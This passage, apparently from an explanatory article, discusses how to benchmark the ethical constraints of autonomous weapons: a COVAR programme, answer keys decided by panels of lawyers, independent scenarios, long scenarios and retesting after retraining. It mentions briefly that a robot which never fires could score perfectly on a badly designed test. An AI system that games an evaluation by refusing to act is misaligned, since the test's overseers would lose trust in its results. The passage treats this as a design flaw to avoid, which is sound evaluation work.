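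Keller's *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* compares the planned benchmarks with technology readiness levels and describes a two-phase, 24-month programme. If work began around the time of the awards, it should finish around the end of 2026. No scores for an actual weapon appear to be public yet, so it is too early to judge whether the benchmarks work.

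Any benchmark needs correct answers to compare the robot's decisions with. These are easy to establish for a hospital marked on a map, but experienced military lawyers may disagree about whether an attack is proportionate. Testers could ask a panel of lawyers to judge each scenario separately and record how far they agree. If the panel splits evenly, the scenario is a poor test of the robot, and the split suggests that a person should make the decision. Nallur notes that researchers often use ethical dilemmas to validate their systems, and that nobody has settled how to do this objectively.

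The scenarios should come from people who didn't write the constraints. They should include cases where the robot ought to act, like the gunman in the clinic, because otherwise a robot that never fired would get a perfect score. Some should also last for hours, to catch individually permissible actions that together amount to a violation.

Test results also go out of date. If engineers retrain the classifier after the trials, its error rates may change, so they need to run the trials again.
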